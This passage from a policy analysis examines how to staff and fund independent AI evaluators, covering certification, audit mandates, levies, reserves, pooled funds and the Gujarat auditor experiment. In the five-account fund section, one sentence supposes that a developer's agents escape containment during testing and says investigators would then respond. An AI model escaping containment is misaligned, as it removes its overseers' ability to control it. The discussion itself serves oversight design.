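The EU's rules for medical devices show how a law can require more inspections than the approved inspectors can carry out. All but the simplest devices need a certificate from a notified body, usually a private organisation that a national authority has approved to inspect manufacturers. After a French company sold breast implants filled with industrial silicone, the EU adopted stricter rules in 2017. Manufacturers had to supply better clinical evidence, and every notified body had to apply for approval again.

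Approval was slow. About 20 notified bodies had been approved when the new rules took effect in May 2021, a year late because of the Covid-19 pandemic, and 36 had been approved by January 2023. That month the European Commission published figures to support a proposal for more time. Manufacturers held 22,793 valid certificates under the old rules in 2022, of which 17,095 were due to expire in the first five months of 2024. By October 2022 the notified bodies had received 8,120 applications under the new rules and issued 1,990 certificates. They expected to have issued only about 7,000 by May 2024.

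Hospitals risked losing devices they relied on, so in March 2023 the EU extended the deadline from May 2024 to the end of 2027 for higher-risk devices and the end of 2028 for others. Besides the shortage of inspectors, many manufacturers had added to the backlog by applying late or sending incomplete files. Perhaps they guessed that the EU wouldn't let their products disappear from hospitals.

Postponing a deadline can hurt the inspectors who prepared for it. A notified body that had hired heavily for 2024 might have had customers who no longer needed it for years. The EU reduced this risk by granting the extra time only to manufacturers that applied by May 2024 and signed an agreement with a notified body by that September. Lawmakers who have to postpone AI audits could likewise let developers wait only if they have already booked an evaluator.

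Illinois is unlikely to repeat the European backlog, because it has eight audits to complete rather than 17,000 expiring certificates to replace, and its auditors don't need a licence. The FRONTIER Act would be more like the European device rules, because it would create a new duty and make evaluators pass a new test at the same time. Commerce would have 180 days just to write the licensing rules. The bill's delayed start would spare developers an impossible deadline, but evaluators would have to pay their staff while they waited for licences.

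### Training and certifying evaluators

SB 315 leaves about 18 months between its enactment and the first audits. That is enough time to teach experienced auditors about AI, or AI researchers how to audit, but hardly enough to train people from scratch. Kalkar and colleagues observe that neither the criteria nor the institutions for certifying AI evaluators exist, so there is no agreed way to tell who is ready.

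They propose a professional certificate modelled on an AI governance certificate from an association of privacy professionals. Holders might have to renew it periodically, as some certified privacy specialists do every two years. Candidates would have to show that they can design an evaluation, interpret its results and recognise when the evidence doesn't support a conclusion. Some tests would be disguised as ordinary work, as in the proficiency schemes for forensic laboratories. These disguised tests resemble the exercises with hidden faults that might keep a public evaluator in practice, and one set could probably serve both purposes.

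Brundage and colleagues suggest several grades with endorsements for particular specialties, because one specialist can't replace another. Kalkar and colleagues would likewise approve each IVO for defined kinds of work, so an IVO qualified to check AI tutors in classrooms couldn't automatically assess cyber risks. A lead organisation could still bring in subcontractors, as the FRONTIER Act would also allow.

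Certification reduces the supply of evaluators before it increases it. If 60 people could do the Illinois audits and 70% passed a new exam at the first attempt, 42 would remain, fewer than the 48 needed if all the audits happened at the same time. Kalkar and colleagues sensibly want to phase requirements in, starting with what an official can check today, such as expertise and documented procedures. That would let evaluators work while they qualify, but people who later fail to qualify would do some of the early audits.

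A government that wants more evaluators will probably have to pay for some of their training. An evaluator bears the full cost of training a recruit, but a developer can hire that person a year later. Grants would spread the cost, as would contracts that require trainees who leave early to repay part of it, though such contracts might deter the people evaluators want to recruit.

### Who wants a mandate, and what it should cover

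In California, industry groups have argued against requiring audits by pointing to the shortage of auditors. *SB 813* (2026), by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, quotes a letter in which the state's Chamber of Commerce and three technology associations called the AI auditing field "virtually non-existent". The committee found that, by July 2026, several California bills had required audits at some stage, but none had become law with that requirement. The best known was SB 53, the state's 2025 law on frontier AI. An earlier draft would have made it very similar to the later Illinois act.

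Waiting may not help, though the associations have a point. Few firms will train auditors for a market that doesn't exist, and each abandoned audit clause gives them less reason to hire when the next one is proposed. A law with a distant start date, like the one in Illinois, gives firms a reason to prepare.

OpenAI and Anthropic both supported SB 315, which places little burden on them. At the prices assumed above, an audit would cost less than 0.1% of the revenue at which the act begins to apply to a developer, and it can't delay a launch. Developers that expect some regulation have good reason to prefer this kind. The two companies' support still helps evaluators, because a legislature is less likely to repeal a duty that the companies have accepted.

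Anthropic has publicly asked for more. Its policy framework of June 2026 would require each developer to engage an evaluator, which could publish a review of the developer's risk report with few restrictions. The framework also asks governments to explore licensing and to help new evaluators get started. But in October Politico published a weaker, confidential bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. According to The Next Web, the bill would not require evaluators to have a licence, would let the government block a model only by showing a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk, and would override some state laws. Anthropic conceded that the bill's wording on state laws was "not precise enough" and promised to rewrite it.

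Amodei's November plan went well beyond that draft. Besides compulsory outside checks and embedded evaluators, he wants government power to stop risky training and a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model helps to build its successor. If evaluators could use that time, even 60 days would include about 43 business days, enough for the 12-person team in the earlier example to finish three evaluations at once. For evaluators who now get ten days' notice, the wait might help more than the rest of the plan.

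The Trump administration prefers promises to mandates and has relied on the White House accord. According to Axios, David Sacks called Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture", meaning that established companies would shape the rules to suit themselves. The cost of audits is weak evidence for this, since both the Illinois act and the FRONTIER Act exempt small developers. Influence over standards is a better reason for concern, because SB 813 requires California to consult working groups that include engineers from competing AI companies, although AI safety experts will sit on them too. The Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* reports a different industry complaint, about the "aggressive auditing regime" in the June draft of the federal bill.

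Fathom supported that draft. In *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate*, published in the Washington Examiner, it argued that the public can't measure how fast AI is advancing because people depend on what developers choose to reveal. Fathom also sponsored SB 813, so it has backed both voluntary verification and a federal mandate. The two are compatible if the voluntary schemes come first and train the evaluators, but developers could also cite a voluntary scheme as a reason not to have a mandate.

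Kalkar and colleagues want IVOs but object to designing them around catastrophes and a handful of developers. They cite a survey in which 91% of North American respondents said their organisations use AI in at least one business function. Those organisations need to know whether a product works safely in their own setting. The same model might draft emails, which needs no outside check, or screen job applicants, which probably does, so a finding about one use shouldn't be applied to another. The argument is sound, though some of the group work at Humane Intelligence, a company that evaluates AI and might gain customers from a wider scope.

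Checking everyday uses of AI would create far more work than checking developers, and most of that work wouldn't depend on launch dates. Evaluators with steady work in hospitals and banks would rely less on any one developer. But, as at Accenture and Vals AI, testers might get out of practice at safety work or leave it for better-paid checks.

A broad mandate could also create a backlog like Europe's. If 5,000 uses of AI each needed a check of 20 person-days a year, the checks would require about 455 people, nearly ten times METR's staff. Lawmakers could begin with one or two kinds of use where mistakes do serious harm, such as hiring or medical triage, and add others once enough evaluators qualify.

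## Pooled funds: collecting from developers and paying evaluators separately

Under the Illinois audit law, a developer chooses and pays its own auditor. With a pooled fund, a separate administrator would choose the evaluators and pay them with the developers' money. An evaluator could then publish an unfavourable report without losing a client. A fund could also keep specialists employed in months when no developer wants a test, although neither of the two main proposals sets money aside for that.

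The idea of a common body goes back at least to *An International Consortium for Evaluations of Societal-Scale Risks from Advanced AI* (Gruetzemacher, Chan and colleagues, 2023), which proposed one made up of developers and evaluators. The paper criticised perverse incentives and the misdirection of evaluators' effort. Anthropic favours pooled funding, and its *Advanced AI Framework* (2026) also suggests that government agencies could rate evaluators and randomly assign the best ones to developers, particularly when the stakes are high.

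### A levy of 0.05% on capital spending

Santeri Koivula of the nonprofit Future of Life Institute and Alejandro Tlaie of SaferAI, also a nonprofit, set out the simpler plan in Tech Policy Press in July 2025. They based it on TÜV, the German inspection associations. More than 20 businessmen founded the first of these to inspect steam boilers after one exploded at a brewery in 1865.

The Frontier Model Forum would start the AI fund by bringing its founding members together and providing the first money. Each leading developer would then contribute 0.05% of its capital spending on general-purpose AI, such as chips and data centres, and philanthropists could add to this. An independent nonprofit would run the fund with advice from industry and civil society. It would approve a set of methods and decide who qualifies as an evaluator, based on their record of red-teaming and their internal security.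 It would then choose an evaluator for each developer, pay it, and replace it after a set period so that the two didn't grow too close. Evaluators would have a protected channel for reporting interference, and developers that retaliated would face sanctions.

Koivula and Tlaie expected $10 million to $50 million from each company, based on capital spending of $19 billion to $100 billion. The arithmetic is right: 0.05% of $19 billion is $9.5 million, and 0.05% of $100 billion is $50 million. But the figures are already out of date. Fortune reported in October 2026 what four of the largest companies planned to spend that year:

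| Company | Planned capital spending, 2026 | 0.05% levy |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon | About $220 billion | $110 million |
| Alphabet (Google) | Up to $205 billion | $103 million |
| Microsoft | About $170 billion | $85 million |
| Meta | Up to $145 billion | $73 million |
| Total | $740 billion | $370 million |

These figures are upper bounds for the four companies, because their spending plans include warehouses, offices and ordinary cloud computing, while the levy would apply only to general-purpose AI. If a quarter of the spending counted, the four would pay about $93 million in total.

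The levy also misses rented computing, because rent is an operating cost. OpenAI and Anthropic rent much of their computing, and a company that owned no data centres could train a leading model and pay almost no levy. Counting rent would fix this, but the fund might then charge twice for the same machines, once when Amazon bought them and again when Anthropic rented them. A levy on the computing a developer uses to train and run its own models would be fairer, though harder to check from published accounts.

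Evaluators could not currently use $370 million. At the illustrative $400,000 per specialist per year, it would pay for 925 specialists, many times METR's staff. A new fund would therefore accumulate unspent money in its first years, which is the easiest time to build a reserve.

### When investment falls

Tying the levy to capital spending makes the fund grow as AI development grows and shrink just as readily in a slump. The same four companies spent about $410 billion in 2025, according to Tom's Hardware, so the upper bound on their levy would have risen from $205 million to $370 million in a year.

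Suppose that in normal years the levy brings in $100 million and the fund spends all of it. Capital spending then drops by 40% and stays there for two years. The fund receives $60 million each year, so it is $40 million short twice, and it needs a reserve of $80 million to keep all its evaluators at work. More generally, if spending is down by a share d₁ in the first year and d₂ in the second, both compared with a normal year, a fund with an annual budget B needs a reserve of

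B(d₁ + d₂)

A fund that spends its whole income can't save up such a reserve. If it budgets for less than the normal levy, it has something to save and also needs a smaller reserve:

| Annual budget | Shortfall in each bad year | Reserve needed | Time to save it |
|---|---|---|---|
| $100 million | $40 million | $80 million | Never |
| $90 million | $30 million | $60 million | 6 years |
| $80 million | $20 million | $40 million | 2 years |
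| $70 million | $10 million | $20 million | 8 months |

A budget of $80 million looks like a sensible compromise. It pays for 200 specialists instead of 250, but after two good years the fund could keep all 200 through the slump.

Charging developers on a three-year average of their spending would delay half of the fund's $80 million loss but would not reduce the total. The levy would bring in $87 million in the first bad year and $73 million in the second, leaving the fund $40 million short by the end of the slump. The bad years would stay in the average after spending recovered, so the fund would lose the other $40 million then.

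I would not count on a slump reducing the need for testing, even if it led to fewer launches. Developers would keep running their existing models, and a company short of money has more reason to cut its own safety staff.

The American audit regulator, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), avoids the problem by setting its budget first and then dividing the bill among listed companies. Congress created it in 2002, after the Enron scandal, to inspect the firms that audit those companies. Under the formula published by the Securities and Exchange Commission, which oversees the PCAOB, each company's share of the bill is its average market value divided by the market value of all the companies combined. If every company lost 40% of its value, each would still owe the same fraction, and the total bill would not change.

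An AI fund could do this by dividing its budget in proportion to capital spending. Under the companies' 2026 plans, Amazon would owe about $30 million of a $100 million budget, Alphabet $28 million, Microsoft $23 million and Meta $20 million (rounded). If all four cut their spending by 40%, they would still owe the same amounts. But if Amazon dropped out, the other three would have to pay 42% more. The PCAOB can spread a missing payment over thousands of companies, while an AI fund with a handful of payers would need a reserve big enough to replace its largest payer for a year, which here is $30 million. A levy that rises and falls with spending would need a much larger reserve, $80 million, to get through a two-year slump.

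### A compulsory fund with five accounts

Kalkar and colleagues proposed a more elaborate fund in November 2026, as part of their plan for IVOs. A law would require companies to pay in advance and would allow the fund to pursue those that didn't. Fees would scale with the expected work, so a developer with several model families or frequent major changes would pay more. A publicly accountable body would approve the fees and the budget, and an outside auditor would check the fund's accounts each year.

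The administrator would divide the money among five accounts:

| Account | What it pays for |
|---|---|
| Core verification | Planned evaluations |
| Protected reserve | Repeating evaluations, responding to incidents and retesting |
| Shared methods and new entrants | Training, proficiency tests, reusable methods and better access to information |
| Public reporting | Summaries of findings across the industry |
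| Administration and oversight | Assigning work, security, audits and appeals |

An IVO would submit a plan for each evaluation it wanted to conduct. An allocation committee would oversee the choice, and its members would serve fixed terms and step aside when they had a conflict of interest. The fund would discard plans that weren't good enough before comparing prices among the rest. If several IVOs qualified, they would take turns or compete. The developer could object to an IVO that had a documented conflict or lacked a necessary skill, but could not pick a replacement.

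IVOs would receive payment in stages, for instance after collecting the data and after delivering the report. They would earn nothing extra for a favourable result or for finding more failures. The rule against paying for each failure is a good one, because such payments would encourage evaluators to pad their reports with trivial failures.

The proposal doesn't include a total cost, but the earlier estimate for the FRONTIER Act can be used to make a rough one. The Act's audits and IVO reports would need about 51 people at 73% utilisation, which would cost $20.4 million a year. Repeating one evaluation in five would add about $3 million. Methods, reporting and administration might add another $6 million, though this figure is a guess. The fund would then cost around $29 million a year, which is about 0.004% of the four companies' planned capital spending in 2026 and less than a tenth of the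 rate that Koivula and Tlaie proposed.

The protected reserve is the most useful of the five accounts for dealing with sudden demand. The fund would release this money when documented events required extra work, and neither the developers nor the original evaluator could veto that work. If a developer's agents escaped containment during testing, investigators could start without waiting for the developer to commission them.

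But having money in reserve does not mean investigators are available, as METR's shortage of people at OpenAI showed. Payment in stages has the same weakness, because an IVO has no stages to complete between assignments. Kalkar and colleagues would consider an IVO's available capacity when assigning work, which rewards an evaluator for keeping staff free but doesn't cover their salaries. Training grants from the third account would keep some specialists busy in quiet months, but the grants are meant to be open and time-limited, so an evaluator could not rely on winning one.

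The fund could also pay a retainer directly to evaluators who promised to supply named specialists within two weeks. The retainer would total $5.6 million a year, which is the cost of the 14 people in the estimate of 51 who are spare capacity. The fund would be better placed to pay this than any one developer because it could count the benefit to all of them, which was enough to justify the wait in the earlier example of the virologist.

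### What happened when Gujarat stopped polluters from choosing their auditors

The best evidence for paying auditors from a pool comes from a two-year experiment with factories in the Indian state of Gujarat. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues ran it with the state's pollution regulator and reported it in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013).

Gujarat already required highly polluting plants to hire an auditor, who visited three times a year to measure their emissions. The regulator had to recertify auditors every two years, could strike them off for false reports, and barred them from auditing the same plant for more than three years in a row. But plants paid about 24,000 rupees for an audit that cost some 40,000 rupees to do properly at a typical textile plant. Many auditors evidently weren't taking all the measurements.

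The researchers randomly put 233 of 473 plants around Ahmedabad and Surat under a new system and left the other 240 under the old one. Under the new system, they assigned each plant an auditor at random and paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees from a central pool. They also sent engineers, unannounced, to repeat a random 20% of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks. In the second year they tied auditors' pay to accuracy, with the most accurate half earning 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

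Under the old system, auditors falsely reported 29% of readings as within the legal limit. The new system cut such false reports by 80%. Some audit firms worked under both systems at the same time and reported more honestly under the new one, so recruiting more honest auditors can't fully explain the improvement.

The plants' pollution also fell by an average of 0.21 standard deviations, mostly because the dirtiest plants, which faced the harshest penalties, polluted water less. The share of readings within the legal limit hardly changed. Part of the estimated fall was due to a few extremely dirty plants in the comparison group. When the researchers capped the most extreme readings, the estimate shrank to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations.

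Assigning evaluators and paying them a flat fee should also work for AI. Assignment takes away the developer's power to reward leniency, and a flat fee that covers the real cost gives evaluators less reason to skip the work. Gujarat's experience is also a warning about relying on rotation, which Koivula and Tlaie recommend. The old system there required auditors to move on after three years, but false reports were still common.

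Spot checks might work even better on AI models than on factories. A factory's emissions vary from day to day, but a developer can store the exact version of a model that the first evaluator tested. A second team could repeat the test months later, so the fund could schedule this work between launches, when evaluators have less to do. The checks would come too late to stop a bad release, but evaluators would know that someone might catch a careless report.

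Paying for accuracy would be harder because biologists may reasonably disagree about how much a chatbot would help a terrorist, whereas engineers measuring the same pollutant should get similar numbers. If bonuses depended on agreeing with the second team, an evaluator who noticed something new could lose one. Bonuses would suit fixed tests or exercises with planted faults better, because someone knows the right answer.

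More auditors also volunteered for the Gujarat scheme than it could use, with 34 to 42 audit firms working in the sample each year. Random assignment would achieve little if only two evaluators could judge a particular biological risk and one of them was busy. Duflo and colleagues introduced the changes as a package, so it is unclear how much of the improvement came from the central pool. Paying auditors for accuracy may have helped by itself, since reported pollution jumped when that pay began. The researchers raised the money for the pool themselves, so the experiment did not test whether polluters would accept a levy.

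### Five ways of making the regulated pay

Other industries have tried compulsory fees and pooled money, though none has exactly the arrangement that Kalkar and colleagues want.

| Scheme | Who sets the payment | Who picks the checker | What happens in a lean year |
|---|---|---|---|
| PCAOB (US) | PCAOB, with the SEC's approval | PCAOB staff inspect audit firms; companies still pick their own auditor | The total holds unless the SEC wants it cut |
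| Drug review fees (US) | Congress | The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) uses its own staff | Annual fees continue if few new drugs arrive |
| Health Effects Institute | Its sponsors, the US government and vehicle makers | Independent committees judge the research | It depends on both sponsors |
| Skilled-person reviews (UK) | Each review has its own price | The financial regulator or the firm | No reviews, no income |
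| Meta's Oversight Board | Meta | Trustees guard members' contracts | The trust pays until its money runs out |

A levy can support a large, well-paid staff of specialists, as the PCAOB's does. Its *2025 Budget by Cost Category* provides for 945 employees and $242.6 million in salaries, an average of about $257,000. That is well above the most CAISI could ordinarily pay that year. The PCAOB also keeps a reserve to cover the first five months of the following year. For a fund that spends $100 million a year, a five-month reserve would be $42 million, enough to cover about one year of the 40% slump in the earlier example.

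The PCAOB's funding fell in 2026 because the SEC had pressed for savings, not because of the stock market. *PCAOB Slashes 2026 Budget, Board Member Salaries in Historic Move* (Ho, 2025) reports that the PCAOB cut its budget by 9.4% to $362.1 million and planned to reduce its staff from 864 to 817. The fee fell by 18.4% to $306 million. The PCAOB had underspent its budgets for years, so the new budget was only about 4% below what it expected to spend in 2025. Even so, the cut shows that a fixed fee protects a fund from a fall in the market but not from an overseer who thinks the fund costs too much.

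Federal budget rules also apply to money that companies have paid. The SEC's *Order Approving Public Company Accounting Oversight Board Budget* (2026) records that the PCAOB had to set aside $22.8 million in 2025 and could not use it until the next year. An AI fund created by Congress might face the same rule, so its designers should seek an exemption or hold a slightly larger reserve.

Drug companies have paid fees since 1992 to fund the FDA's review of their products. Most of the money now comes from annual charges on drugs already on sale, and the rest from fees for new applications. An AI fund could copy this split. If it charged only for each new model, its income would rise and fall with launches, which is the problem the fund is meant to solve. Congress has to renew the FDA's fees every five years, and the agency negotiates its review targets with the industry before each renewal.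 This is a weakness, because companies can press for faster reviews while the agency's income is at stake.

Britain's Financial Conduct Authority can order a bank to undergo a review by an outside "skilled person". Either the regulator or the bank may appoint the reviewer, but the bank always pays. A similar power would suit AI incidents, since an agency could start an investigation without finding the money first. But it would not keep reviewers available between investigations, when they would need income from other work, as Accenture's testers do.

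The Health Effects Institute, which studies air pollution, takes money from both the US Environmental Protection Agency and the vehicle industry. One committee oversees its research and another reviews the results, so neither sponsor judges the work. Having two kinds of sponsor also gives the institute some protection against a sudden loss of funding. If each paid half and one halved its contribution, the institute would lose a quarter of its income.

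Meta gave up more control over money it had already paid. Its Oversight Board hears appeals about what the company removes from its platforms. Meta put an initial $130 million, meant to last six years, into a trust that it can't revoke. The trust holds the members' contracts, and nobody can end one without the trustees' consent. For an evaluator, this would be the most secure of the five arrangements in the short run, because an angry developer couldn't stop the next month's pay. But Meta decides whether to top up the trust, so the board depends more on the company's goodwill as the balance runs down.

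### The AI Safety Fund and the problem of voluntary payment

In October 2023, the four founders of the Frontier Model Forum (Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI) and several philanthropists pooled more than $10 million in a fund, according to the Forum's *AI Safety Fund*. The fund pays for research, including work on better evaluations, but does not assign evaluators to developers, so it tests only part of the pooled-fund idea.

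The fund made its first grants in April 2024, and its second call for proposals closed in January 2025. The Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees*, published in December 2025, listed eleven organisations chosen from more than 100 applicants, including Apollo Research, SecureBio and Faculty. They received just over $5 million in total, an average of about $460,000 each, which is enough to pay for one specialist for a little over a year.

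Eleven months is a long time to wait for a decision if a team has salaries to pay, though some winners may have been told and paid before the announcement. Part of the delay probably came from a change of administrator. The Meridian Institute, an independent nonprofit, ran the fund until June 2025, when it announced that it was closing down. The Forum then took over. This could happen without anyone intending it, but it put the developers' own trade body in charge of money that was supposed to be independent of them. A better-designed fund would name a second independent administrator in advance.

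Contributions have also been limited. Amazon and Meta joined the Forum in May 2024, but the only companies its later descriptions of the fund name as supporters are the four founders, though Amazon or Meta may have contributed without being named. By December 2025 the Forum was writing about spending the remaining money on narrow projects, and it mentioned no new money. The whole fund, over more than two years, was less than a thirtieth of the upper bound on what a 0.05% levy would raise in 2026 alone.

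Developers have good reason not to contribute to a pooled fund, even when all of them would gain if everyone did. Suppose four developers each consider giving $10 million, and every dollar in the fund is worth 30 cents to each of them, because safer models anywhere reduce the risk of a scandal that hurts the whole industry. If all four pay, the fund has $40 million and each developer gets $12 million of benefit, a net gain of $2 million. If one developer stays out while the other three pay, it gets $9 million of benefit and spends nothing.

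Koivula and Tlaie hope that developers will pay anyway, and some might, to protect their reputations. But a company could drop out of a voluntary fund in the first bad year, when evaluators would most need its money. Only a law would reliably prevent that. Until there is one, customers such as government departments could refuse to buy from developers that don't contribute.

### Competition law, control of the fund and speed

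Competition authorities are often suspicious when rivals pool money and agree on how to spend it. Koivula and Tlaie think an independent nonprofit with civil society members involved would help ease these concerns. It probably would, as long as the administrator, not the developers, negotiated with evaluators. If the developers agreed among themselves to buy only through the fund at its prices, evaluators could complain of a buyers' cartel. A compulsory fee is safer because the companies would be obeying a law, not making a deal with each other.

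The administrator would also need to know when each developer plans to launch. Those dates would be valuable to rivals, so the administrator could share them only with the evaluators concerned. Seeing all the dates would also let it spread out the work that doesn't have to happen just before a launch.

Whoever controls the administrator controls much of the field's income. Kalkar and colleagues would bar both developers and evaluators from governing it, while the 2023 consortium would have had both as members. Their rule addresses capture by the industry but not by politicians. In January 2026 the SEC appointed a new chairman and three new members to the PCAOB's five-member board (SEC, 2026). The new chairman had spent forty years at Ernst & Young, one of the firms the PCAOB inspects, before retiring in 2019. That experience may make him a better regulator. But the SEC's chairman had just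 complained that the PCAOB's fee "functions as a tax" (SEC, 2026), and replacing most of a board at once is an effective way to change what it does. Staggered terms would make it harder to replace so many members together.

An evaluator in a dispute with the fund would also have few other sources of work. At present, one that offends Anthropic can still work for OpenAI. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, made a related point about embedded evaluators when he cautioned that a handful of organisations should not control oversight, according to AFP. Evaluators should therefore have a right to appeal against losing work, and donors would be wise to keep funding some of them separately. METR, for example, could then keep publishing research that the fund's administrator found inconvenient.

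Speed is the easiest of these problems to fix. Evaluators often get too little notice before a launch for the fund to invite plans, compare them, consult a committee and hear the developer's objections. The fund could instead do nearly all of this once a year, by approving several evaluators for each kind of risk, agreeing their daily rates, settling any conflicts of interest and drawing up a rota. When a model arrived, the administrator would call the next team on the rota with people free. The researchers in Gujarat similarly assigned plants to audit firms at the start of each year, in proportion to how many teams each firm had.
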